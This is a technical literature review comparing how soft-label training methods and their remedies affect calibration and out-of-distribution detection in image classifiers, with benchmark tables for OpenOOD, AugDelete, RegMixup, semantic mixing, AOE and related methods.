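The companion study, *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), tested 525 released classifiers on classes they weren't trained to recognize. These OOD classes came from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that contains the usual 1,000 classes. For each network, the researchers ranked the OOD classes from easy to hard by the network's average confidence on 150 images of each class. They then tested the network on other images from these classes, at eleven levels of difficulty.

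In matched pairs, distillation again improved AUROC, and at most of the harder levels it did so more than any other training method. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped more at the easier levels, but this comparison is doubtful because the OOD classes came from the same collection, and the pretrained networks had probably been trained on many of them.

Accuracy correlated fairly well with OOD detection across all the networks (0.65), but less well among the most accurate fifth (0.34 to 0.43). A narrow range of accuracy would normally lower the correlation somewhat in any group, so the drop is weak evidence that recipes tuned for accuracy harm detection.

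For most of the networks, the maximum logit score detected unseen classes less well than the maximum softmax probability. With torchvision's older ResNet-50, tested on different images, the maximum logit score did better. Widespread use of soft labels could explain part of this difference, since they harm the maximum logit score in particular. They can't explain all of it, because some vision transformers, including the best detector in the study, improved greatly with the maximum logit score.

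Zhang and colleagues, who built the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, object that each network in this study is tested on its own set of OOD classes, which makes comparisons between networks ambiguous. The objection also applies to the matched pairs. If distillation changes which classes are hard for a network, the two networks in a pair are tested on different images. A fixed benchmark avoids this problem, though its choice of images can favour some networks.

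### The 2022 OpenOOD ranking

In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared 35 methods using common training settings, including an 18-layer ResNet and 100 passes through the data for the CIFAR experiments. They concluded that data augmentation was the most effective type of method and listed Mixup among the methods with excellent results.

The augmentation group consisted of Mixup, CutMix and PixMix. PixMix blends photographs with other pictures, such as fractals, but keeps the hard label. It reached an AUROC of 93.1% on near OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, the highest of all the methods. Mixup and CutMix ranged from 85.3% to 87.8%, while an ordinary hard-label network scored 86.9% with the maximum softmax probability. On far OOD inputs, Mixup and CutMix ranged from 86.4% to 90.2%, compared with 89.6% for the hard-label network.

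On CIFAR-100, the two soft-label methods did slightly better than hard labels. They scored 80.5% to 80.7% on near inputs, compared with 80.1% for hard labels, and 78.6% to 79.2% on far inputs, compared with 77.6%. Yang and colleagues ran each method only once, so gains of this size are uncertain. They didn't test any of the augmentation methods on ImageNet.

PixMix therefore explains much more of the group's high ranking than soft labels do. The ranking is weak evidence that Mixup improves OOD detection, and it doesn't contradict the finding that Mixup harms detection on ImageNet.

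### What changed in OpenOOD v1.5

The benchmark's next edition added ImageNet results for some augmentation methods and changed many of the test images, some of which had been misleading. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found in *In or Out?* that more than half of the images in some popular OOD test sets for ImageNet contained objects from the known classes.

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 90% on truly unfamiliar images, but half of the images in the out-of-distribution (OOD) test set show known objects. If the detector correctly treats those as familiar, its AUROC on them is 50%, which lowers its overall AUROC to 70%. Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement test set called NINCO and checked every image in it for known objects. OpenOOD v1.5 uses NINCO as one of its two near-OOD sets for ImageNet.

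Another old test set, ImageNet-O, was biased against ResNet-50 and softmax confidence because its images were selected for being hard to detect with that network and score. The 2022 edition included it among the near OOD images for ImageNet. Version 1.5 dropped it and moved two other sets, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, from the near group to the far group.

These changes probably explain why the ranking of scores also changed. On near OOD images for ImageNet, the k-nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 80.8% in the 2022 edition, against 73.6% for the maximum logit score. In v1.5, they had AUROCs of 71.1% and 76.5%, respectively. AUROCs from the two editions can't be compared, even though both used a ResNet-50.

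### Results under one protocol

OpenOOD v1.5 uses 18-layer ResNets for CIFAR and for ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and trains them for 100 epochs, usually three times per method. Most results for the full ImageNet use a single ResNet-50. The benchmark sets aside some OOD images for choosing settings and keeps their classes out of the test. It averages AUROC separately over the near and far OOD sets.

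The published results don't include plain Mixup or label smoothing. The closest method is RegMixup, which adds the Mixup loss on blended images to the usual hard-label loss on unblended ones, so the network still learns to be confident about ordinary photographs.

Xiong and colleagues followed the same protocol as Zhang and colleagues, so the table combines their results. Each number in the table is the average of the near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC. The hard-label result for torchvision comes from the older weights. ReAct is a score that caps large activations before computing the logits.

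| Soft-label method | Training data | OOD score | AUROC, hard labels | AUROC, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegMixup | CIFAR-100 | Maximum softmax probability | 79.0% | 79.9% |
| RegMixup | ImageNet-200 | Maximum softmax probability | 86.7% | 87.5% |
| RegMixup | ImageNet-200 | Maximum logit | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| RegMixup | ImageNet-200 | ASH | 88.1% | 86.1% |
| Mixup | ImageNet-200 | Maximum logit | 87.0% | 84.0% |
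| RegMixup | ImageNet | Maximum softmax probability | 80.6% | 81.7% |
| RegMixup | ImageNet | ReAct | 85.5% | 85.1% |
| RegMixup | ImageNet | ASH | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| Newer torchvision recipe | ImageNet | Maximum logit | 83.0% | 72.8% |
| Newer torchvision recipe | ImageNet | k-nearest-neighbour | 80.6% | 79.9% |

The table leaves out ASH with the torchvision weights because the two papers give different figures for the older network. Xiong and colleagues report 84.0%, and Zhang and colleagues report 87.0%. They may have used different settings for ASH. The newer weights' 53.5% is far below both figures.

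### Why the results disagree

The choice of OOD score makes the clearest difference. On ImageNet-200, RegMixup improved detection with the maximum softmax probability, made no difference with the maximum logit score and worsened detection with ASH. A study that tried only one of these scores could have reached any of the three conclusions. RegMixup might therefore help a user who relies on softmax confidence but hurt one who chooses the score that works best on a hard-label network.

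RegMixup's gains were similar on small and large datasets. With the maximum softmax probability, it gained 0.9 points on CIFAR-100, 0.7 on ImageNet-200 and 1.1 on the full ImageNet, which has 24 times as many training images as CIFAR-100. Plain Mixup could behave differently, because its network never trains on ordinary photographs with hard labels, but there are no matching results for it.

Whether inputs are near or far OOD explains little either. With ASH on ImageNet-200, RegMixup lost 3.0 points on near inputs and 1.2 on far ones. With ReAct on the full ImageNet, it gained 0.3 points on near inputs and lost 1.2 on far ones.

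Tuning probably accounts for part of the disagreement. Torchvision's developers chose their recipe for accuracy. The recipe combines two kinds of soft label over a long training run. OpenOOD v1.5 uses a short training schedule and selects checkpoints with the help of OOD validation images. For the full ImageNet, it also fine-tunes an existing hard-label network for 30 passes if a method's creators haven't released a network trained with it. If RegMixup's network was fine-tuned this way, it had less time to lose what it had learned from hard labels.

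OpenOOD v1.5 also concludes that data augmentation helps OOD detection, but five of the six augmentation methods it tested keep hard labels. The best of them, AugMix, blends each image with altered copies of itself. Combined with ASH, it reached an AUROC of 82.2% on near-OOD inputs for ImageNet, compared with 78.2% for ordinary training and 78.5% for RegMixup.

Soft labels may also have affected the benchmark's comparison of architectures. Zhang and colleagues found that torchvision's vision transformers were no better at OOD detection than its older ResNet-50, despite being about five points more accurate. ASH and ReAct did much worse on the transformers, and the researchers suggest that most scores suit convolutional networks better. But the torchvision transformer in the survey of 523 classifiers was trained with label smoothing, Mixup and CutMix, while the older ResNet-50 was trained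 with hard labels. ASH's performance also collapsed on the newer ResNet-50, which differs from the older one only in its training recipe. At least some of the transformers' apparent weakness may therefore come from their training labels.

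## Experiments that remove or redesign the soft label

If soft labels cause the harm to OOD detection, removing them or changing the part responsible should reverse it. Logit normalisation, class-adjusted Mixup and Mixup inference in training have already partly repaired the damage to ranking or calibration. Tests of most of the remedies below also provide evidence about unfamiliar classes.

### Retraining the last layer on hard labels

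Xiong and colleagues' AugDelete starts from a trained network. It passes the training images through the network once, stores their features, and then continues training only the last layer, on hard labels and without augmentation.

The table adds AugDelete's AUROC to the earlier comparison of torchvision's older (hard-label) and newer (soft-label) ResNet-50 weights.

| OOD score | Older weights | Newer weights | Newer weights with AugDelete |
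|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 83.02% | 72.84% | 83.08% |
| ASH | 83.97% | 53.53% | 81.70% |
| NNGuide | 86.68% | 65.77% | 77.54% |
| k-nearest-neighbour | 80.64% | 79.91% | 79.91% |

The maximum logit score regained all the AUROC it had lost, and accuracy fell only from 80.9% to 80.3%, still four points above the older weights. FPR95 recovered only partly, falling from 84.8% to 63.1%, compared with 53.0% for the older weights. The features had therefore kept most of the information required for this score, but the last layer trained with soft labels did not use it.

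On 200 ImageNet classes, AugDelete slightly improved networks trained with random erasing or TrivialAugment, which keep hard labels, and improved those trained with label smoothing or Mixup much more. This contrast is better evidence against soft labels than the recovery alone, because retraining the last layer might help any network, whatever its labels.

AugDelete leaves the features unchanged, so the k-nearest-neighbour score, which uses only features, can't test the remedy. NNGuide is more informative because it uses both logits and features. After AugDelete, it was still nine points below its value with the older weights, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that soft labels had damaged the features too. That is probably right, but the damage is hard to identify. The k-nearest-neighbour score fell by less than a point on the same features, and NNGuide did worse after AugDelete than either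 the maximum logit or the k-nearest-neighbour score.

The 200-class experiments also suggest some damage to the features. AugDelete raised the combined recipe's AUROC with the maximum logit score from 82.8% to 85.6%, closing only about two thirds of the gap to the basic recipe's 87.0%.

AugDelete can repair a downloaded network using only a fraction of the training images. A tenth of them gave a large improvement, and the benefit levelled off at 20% to 30%. Xiong and colleagues don't report ECE, but hard labels usually raise confidence, so getting calibrated probabilities will usually require fitting a new temperature afterwards.

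### Adding hard labels back to Mixup

RegMixup adds the Mixup loss to the usual hard-label loss. For an ordinary image with hard label $y$ and prediction $p$, and a blend with label $\tilde y$ and prediction $\tilde p$, the total is

$$H(y,p)+H(\tilde y,\tilde p)$$

Plain Mixup has only the second term. With both, the network has to process two sets of images at each step.

Xiong and colleagues compared the two on 200 ImageNet classes, using the maximum logit score. The last row adds another loss term, described below.

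| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic recipe, hard labels | 86.37% | 87.00% | 46.90% |
| Mixup | 86.87% | 84.00% | 57.81% |
| RegMixup | 87.58% | 86.97% | 48.03% |
| Mixup as revised in AugRevise | 87.28% | 87.72% | 42.09% |

With the maximum logit score, RegMixup removed nearly all of Mixup's harm, and it was more accurate than either alternative. Its blended images still had soft labels, so plain Mixup's harm seems to come from never training the network on an ordinary image with a hard label. In the OpenOOD results, however, RegMixup still lowered AUROC with ASH.

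The best evidence on RegMixup's calibration comes from Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025). *Beyond One-Hot Labels* compares many training methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, using ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Before temperature scaling, RegMixup had a lower ECE than hard labels in five of the six comparisons. After scaling, the two were practically equal on CIFAR-10, but RegMixup had a lower ECE on the other two datasets, for example 1.98% against 2.93% with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. RegMixup also had a lower ECE than plain Mixup in all six comparisons after scaling, so the extra hard-label term seems to help calibration as well.

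AugRevise goes further by controlling how the scores of ordinary images compare with those of blends. Let $S=\sum_k e^{z_k}$ for an ordinary image, let $\tilde S$ be the same sum for the blend, and let $m$ be the larger of $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. AugRevise adds this term to the RegMixup loss:

$$-\frac{1}{1+m}\log\frac{S}{S+\tilde S}-\frac{m}{1+m}\log\frac{\tilde S}{S+\tilde S}$$

It is lowest when $\tilde S=mS$. The negative energy of the ordinary image, $\log S$, should then exceed the blend's by $\ln(1/m)$, which is 0.69 for an even blend and 0.36 for a 70/30 blend. Xiong and colleagues describe this as fixing the ratio between the largest logits, but the formula fixes the ratio between the sums of exponentials, and therefore a difference between logits.

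The term also penalises gaps that are too large. For an even blend, its value is 0.69 with no gap, 0.64 at the target and 1.05 with a gap of 3. As written, it therefore favours a small gap over pushing blends down as far as possible. In the trained networks, the maximum logit separated ordinary images from blends better than under RegMixup, and blends were harder to tell from OOD images. This is the intended effect, but it's not obvious from the formula why the term would produce it.

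The full AugRevise recipe also uses random erasing and TrivialAugment, leaves out label smoothing, and finishes with AugDelete. Its AUROC on the 200 classes was 87.9%, and restoring label smoothing lowered it to 87.2%. On the full ImageNet, AugRevise reached 84.8% with the maximum logit score and 82.6% with the k-nearest-neighbour score, compared with 83.0% and 80.6% for the older torchvision weights. The k-nearest-neighbour gain means the features improved too, which AugDelete can't achieve. Some of that gain may come from the added augmentations rather than the labels. Xiong and colleagues don't report ECE for AugRevise either.

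### Virtual smoothing classes

Virtual smoothing holds down the probability of the correct class, as label smoothing does, but doesn't push the wrong classes towards equal probabilities. Zhou and colleagues, who ran the wide sweep of smoothing strengths on CIFAR and ImageNet, add $V$ extra classes that correspond to nothing in the data. The label is

$$\tilde q_k=\begin{cases}(1-\alpha)\,q_k & \text{for the } K \text{ real classes}\\ \alpha/V & \text{for the } V \text{ virtual classes}\end{cases}$$

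With four real classes, four virtual ones and $\alpha=0.1$, the training label for a cat photograph is 0.9 for cat, 0 for dog, fox and truck, and 0.025 for each virtual class. At test time, softmax uses only the real logits. If these are 4 for cat, 2, 1 and 0 for the other real classes, and each virtual logit is 0.4, the probability of cat is 0.83, compared with 0.76 when the virtual classes are included.

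The virtual classes restrain the correct logit, but dog can still have a higher logit than truck. The label also puts no ceiling on confidence at test time, because training can keep pushing the wrong real logits down. It therefore avoids the underconfidence that label smoothing builds in, but it doesn't guarantee good calibration. That has to come from the experiments, which set $V$ equal to $K$:

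| ECE | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 3.1% | 9.4% | 10.5% |
| Label smoothing, best-calibrated $\alpha$ | 5.6% | 13.8% | 6.0% |
| Label smoothing, most accurate $\alpha$ | 34.7% | 69.5% | 10.6% |
| Virtual smoothing, worst-calibrated $\alpha$ | 2.1% | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| Virtual smoothing, most accurate $\alpha$ | 1.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% |

Models trained with virtual smoothing were better calibrated than those trained with hard labels at every smoothing strength, so $\alpha$ could be chosen for accuracy without losing this advantage. Zhou and colleagues state that the advantage remains after temperature scaling.

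Distillation can test whether a teacher's logits still contain information about similarities between classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, a student reached 65.3% accuracy with a hard-label teacher, 54.2% with a label-smoothed teacher and 66.4% with a virtual-smoothing teacher. The label-smoothed teacher was more accurate than the hard-label teacher, so poor teacher accuracy doesn't explain why its student did worse.

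The OOD evidence is much narrower. Zhou and colleagues tested virtual smoothing only in networks that also trained on real outliers, and only at $\alpha=0.05$, although the strengths that gave the best accuracy on CIFAR were between 0.5 and 0.9. Adding it to outlier exposure raised AUROC from 98.9% to 99.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.4% to 92.8% on CIFAR-100. Ordinary label smoothing at the same strength raised AUROC to 99.1% on CIFAR-10 and left it unchanged on CIFAR-100, so weak smoothing did little harm when the training data included outliers. Virtual smoothing remains untested for OOD detection in networks trained without outliers, which is where label smoothing is harmful.

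### Equal wrong classes without a fixed target

The opposite design keeps the pressure towards equal wrong classes and frees the correct one. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Label Smoothing for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that equal wrong classes teach useful features, and that the harm comes from the fixed target for the correct class, which shrinks the largest logit. They train on hard labels with a penalty:

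$$H(q,p)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\ne k^*}(p_k-\bar p)^2}$$

Here $k^*$ is the predicted class, $\bar p$ is the average probability of the other classes, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root is the standard deviation of the other classes' probabilities. In the main experiments, the penalty applies only to images that the network classifies correctly. For the cat photograph with logits 4, 2, 1 and 0, the standard deviation is about 0.04, so at $c=5$ the penalty is about 0.2, similar to the hard-label loss.

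Xu and colleagues split five small image datasets into known and unknown classes, with between 4 and 20 known classes, and averaged over five random splits. These are the AUROCs from their shorter training runs:

| Training | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 87.1% | 89.3% |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha=0.1$ | 86.4% | 86.6% |
| Adaptive smoothing, $c=10$ | 87.6% | 89.8% |

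Label smoothing again harmed the maximum logit score more, and adaptive smoothing reversed the harm with both scores. Its gain over hard labels is less certain. In longer runs with stronger augmentation, adaptive smoothing at $c=5$ raised AUROC with the maximum logit by only 0.1 points. FPR95 with that score improved on three datasets but got worse on the other two, rising from 11.5% to 14.0% on one of them.

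The contrast was larger on photographs of diseased rice leaves. With the maximum softmax probability, AUROC was 92.4% with hard labels, 81.2% with label smoothing and 92.5% with adaptive smoothing at $c=5$. Contrary to the general pattern, label smoothing improved detection on average with a score that uses the size of the network's gradients, but that score was already a poor detector.

These results suggest that the fixed target for the correct class causes most of the harm to OOD detection. They don't rule out harm from making the wrong classes equal, because the penalty acts on probabilities and almost vanishes when the network is confident. If cat has probability 0.999 and dog has the remaining 0.001, the penalty at $c=5$ is only about 0.002, though dog's logit may be far above truck's. Label smoothing would penalise that gap much more heavily. Xu and colleagues don't report calibration.

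### Blended classes in place of blended pixels

Mixup's blended images look like double exposures, and their label proportions don't match what people see. Luo and colleagues replace both the images and the labels. Their method, semantic mixing, uses a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise. Starting from the same noise, the model makes one image of a cat, one of a dog, and several of an animal in between.

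The proportions given to the generator are a poor guide to the result, because a picture may change abruptly from cat to dog. Luo and colleagues therefore estimate the label from the features of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Let $E$ be the features of the generated image, and let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be the prototypes of the two classes, built from the features of real images. The position of the image between the prototypes is

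$$t=\frac{(E-P_j)\cdot(P_i-P_j)}{\|P_i-P_j\|^2}$$

and class $i$ gets the label weight

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(t-1/2)}}$$

An image halfway between the prototypes gets 0.5. The number $s$, chosen on validation data, sets how quickly the label sharpens towards either class.

Real images keep hard labels and the usual cross-entropy loss, while generated images use the squared error $\frac1K\|p-\tilde q\|^2$. Luo and colleagues prove that when a network can only partly distinguish two similar images, cross-entropy fits the sharper label more closely, while squared error treats the two labels equally. For example, if the labels for cat are 0.9 and 0.6 but the network's two predictions can differ by at most 0.1, cross-entropy is lowest at about 0.815 and 0.715, and squared error at 0.8 and 0.7, so the bias toward the sharper label is small in this case.

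They tested the parts of the method on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50, using squared error for all the added images:

| Added images | Their labels | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.6% | 2.9% |
| Generated | Hard | 10.8% | 2.5% |
| Generated | Proportions given to the generator | 5.2% | 3.3% |
| Generated | Estimated with CLIP | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Mixup blends | Mixup's proportions | 2.5% | 2.5% |

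The first three labellings of the generated images make a good test because little else changes between them. Compared with hard labels, rough soft labels lowered ECE before correction but raised it afterwards, as Wang and colleagues found for Mixup. Better soft labels lowered it both before and after correction. So soft labels need not make confidence harder to correct, provided the uncertainty they encode matches how ambiguous the image is.

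Part of the improvement may come from tuning $s$. On CIFAR-100, $s$ was 2.3, so even an image at its class prototype gets a label of only 0.76. Adjusting $s$ therefore changes overall confidence, much as a temperature does, which helps explain why the fitted temperature was usually 1 afterwards. Tuning can't explain the whole improvement, because temperature scaling of the hard-label network left more than twice the calibration error. Semantic mixing also had the lowest ECE on CIFAR-10, at 0.54%, but both ResNets have this same ECE and identical values on a second measure, which may be a copying error.

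For OOD detection, Luo and colleagues scored each image by the entropy of the softmax probabilities. The hard-label network in this table has temperature scaling:

| Training | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 against Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 against Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 86.7% | 88.1% | 76.4% | 80.1% |
| Label smoothing | 75.2% | 76.3% | 72.9% | 77.5% |
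| Mixup | 82.1% | 84.1% | 78.5% | 81.6% |
| RegMixup | 87.8% | 87.5% | 76.0% | 80.7% |
| Semantic mixing | 91.8% | 91.1% | 79.0% | 80.5% |

Semantic mixing beat hard labels in every column, by a clear margin on CIFAR-10, though plain Mixup beat semantic mixing in the last column. All of these OOD sets contain small photographs of objects, and the experiment uses only one score, so it provides no evidence on far OOD inputs or on the maximum logit, where soft labels do most harm. CLIP also learned from far more images than the other networks, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain in detection comes from that extra training data. Even so, this is the strongest result for a soft label that improves both tasks.

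### Smoothing that varies by example

FedLAS, the method of Bahavan and colleagues, keeps label smoothing but gives each image its own strength:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{2\alpha}{1+e^{-b\,g_i n_i}}$$

The quantity $n_i$ is the summed size of the image's features, measured in standard deviations from a running average. Bahavan and colleagues treat it as a sign of confidence that saturates less than softmax does. The gate $g_i$ is 1 or −1, and $b$ sets the sensitivity. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $b=4$, an image half a standard deviation above average gets a strength of 0.088 if the gate is 1 and 0.012 if it is −1. A gate of 1 is meant to restrain overconfidence, and a gate of −1 is meant to counter underconfidence.

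A small network sets the gate from the logits. It appears to be trained on the classification loss, which doesn't measure calibration, so it's unclear why the two settings should match the two kinds of error. FedLAS did, however, leave little underconfidence on test data.

| ECE | Hard labels | Hard labels with temperature scaling | Label smoothing | FedLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 5.9% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
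| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 5.7% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 13.6% | 2.9% | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 12.9% | 3.1% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 5.0% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

FedLAS improved on ordinary smoothing in four of the six cases. It beat temperature-scaled hard labels only on CIFAR-10. The hard-label figure there, about 3.7% after scaling, looks poor because Luo and colleagues report about 1% for the same kinds of network. Bahavan and colleagues don't apply temperature scaling to FedLAS itself.

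A second version builds on margin-based label smoothing, which penalises only logits more than a fixed margin below the largest. It lowered ECE in all six cases, though by less than half a point in four. In a fine-grained test on aircraft types, however, it raised a vision transformer's ECE from 21.9% to 24.0%, while the version based on ordinary smoothing lowered it from 20.5% to 12.4%.

Both static kinds of smoothing had a lower AUROC than hard labels in OOD tests on CIFAR. FedLAS, which varies the smoothing strength, narrowed the gap but did not close it. For instance, adding it to margin-based smoothing raised AUROC from 77.2% to 84.2% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Bahavan and colleagues ran these tests only on the CIFAR networks, not on the larger photographs or the transformer.

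### Agreement between neighbours

Neighborhood Smoothing leaves the labels hard and takes its softness from similar images. After an initial period of training, Horowitz and Gal link each training image to the ten with the most similar features. From then on the loss is

$$H(q,p)+w\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in \mathcal E}\mathrm{JS}(p_i,p_j)$$

where $\mathcal E$ is the set of links and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two predictions are identical. The weight $w$ shrinks as training continues. In effect, each neighbour's current prediction serves as an extra soft target.

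Their analysis works out when agreement helps. Let two neighbours have true chances of being correct $a_i$ and $a_j$, and calibration errors $e_i$ and $e_j$ (confidence minus true chance). If the network predicts the same class for both, replacing each confidence by their average reduces the expected squared error exactly when

$$(a_i-a_j)^2<\mathbb E\bigl[(e_i-e_j)^2\bigr]$$

Suppose a classifier's predictions for two neighbouring photographs each have an 80% chance of being correct. If its confidences are 0.95 and 0.75, averaging them to 0.85 cuts the summed squared error from 0.025 to 0.005. If both confidences are 0.95, averaging changes nothing. Making neighbours agree can't remove overconfidence they share, but adjusting the temperature can, so the two corrections should complement each other.

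Horowitz and Gal judge this mainly by cross-entropy on test data. After temperature scaling:

| Data and network | Hard labels | Label smoothing | Neighborhood Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.186 | 0.219 | 0.170 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 0.158 | 0.183 | 0.157 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.849 | 0.895 | 0.794 |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 0.807 | 0.837 | 0.761 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.442 | 1.456 | 1.410 |
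| 20 Newsgroups, convolutional network | 0.731 | 0.636 | 0.729 |

On all the image data, label smoothing was worse than hard labels and Neighborhood Smoothing was better than both. In all three controls, linking random images gave a higher cross-entropy than linking similar ones, so softening alone doesn't explain the benefit. On 20 Newsgroups the order reversed and label smoothing was best by a wide margin, so results on photographs may not carry over to text.

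The method also improved the ranking of correct predictions above mistakes in all five image settings. Label smoothing usually worsens this ranking, so soft labels can help selective classification when their softness comes from similar images. The main experiments don't include OOD detection.

### Less uniform labels for outliers

Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, argue that the uniform label in outlier exposure is too soft. A network trained on cats, dogs, foxes and trucks should give an image of a school bus a higher probability of being a truck than a cat, but the uniform label assigns equal probability to all four classes.

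AOE uses the network's own prediction for the outlier, softened by a temperature $T$, as the label. If the logit for truck is 4 and the others are 0, the prediction gives truck 0.95. At $T=4$ the label gives truck 0.48 and the other classes 0.17 or 0.18 each, while the uniform label would give each class 0.25. The network learns $T$ during training, between limits of 1 and 10. With $p_T$ for the softened prediction, $u$ for the uniform distribution and $D$ for a divergence between distributions, the loss is

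$$H(q,p_{\text{in}})+w\,\bigl[D(p_T,u)+D(p_{\text{out}},p_T)\bigr]$$

The first divergence pulls the label towards uniform, and the second pulls the prediction towards the label. Both are zero only when the prediction is uniform. AOE therefore has the same optimum as outlier exposure but pushes predictions towards it less strongly, so more of the resemblance to trucks remains.

Wan and colleagues support the idea with a theorem in which too much flattening lowers an upper limit on the separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A lower limit on what is possible doesn't prove that the actual separation falls, so the experiments matter more. They follow the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark with an 18-layer ResNet. The table gives FPR95 for the version that trains $T$ and the network together:

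| Training data | Near OOD, uniform labels | Near OOD, AOE | Far OOD, uniform labels | Far OOD, AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 17.4% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.7% | 30.1% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | 52.6% | 50.8% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

AOE was better throughout, but only the gain on far inputs for CIFAR-100 was large. The paper's headline figures are slightly higher in two places because it reports the better of two versions of AOE in each setting. Learning the temperature has less effect than changing the label. With $T$ fixed at 4.5, FPR95 on far inputs was 11.4% on CIFAR-10 and 46.3% on CIFAR-100, though the second figure varied by nearly ten points between runs.

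On average, AOE also improved three other methods that train on outliers, for both near and far inputs. On ImageNet-200, however, an ordinary hard-label network trained without outliers had a higher AUROC on far inputs than AOE (90.1% against 89.2%). Wan and colleagues report accuracy on the familiar classes but not calibration in their main comparisons.

### Gains on both tasks

The next table compares each remedy with hard-label training or, for AOE, with ordinary outlier exposure. Calibration here means ECE before temperature scaling, except for Neighborhood Smoothing.

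| Remedy | Calibration | OOD detection | Reported gains on both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugDelete | Not reported | Restores the maximum logit score, not NNGuide | No |
| RegMixup | Better in most tests | Depends on the score and dataset | Partly |
| AugRevise | Not reported | Better | No |
| Virtual smoothing | Better | Better, tested only with outliers in training | Yes, with outliers |
| Adaptive smoothing | Not reported | Slightly better on average | No |
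| Semantic mixing | Better | Better, tested only on near OOD inputs | Yes |
| FedLAS | Better | Worse than hard labels, better than label smoothing | No |
| Neighborhood Smoothing | Better cross-entropy after temperature scaling | Not reported | No |
| AOE | Not reported | Better | No |
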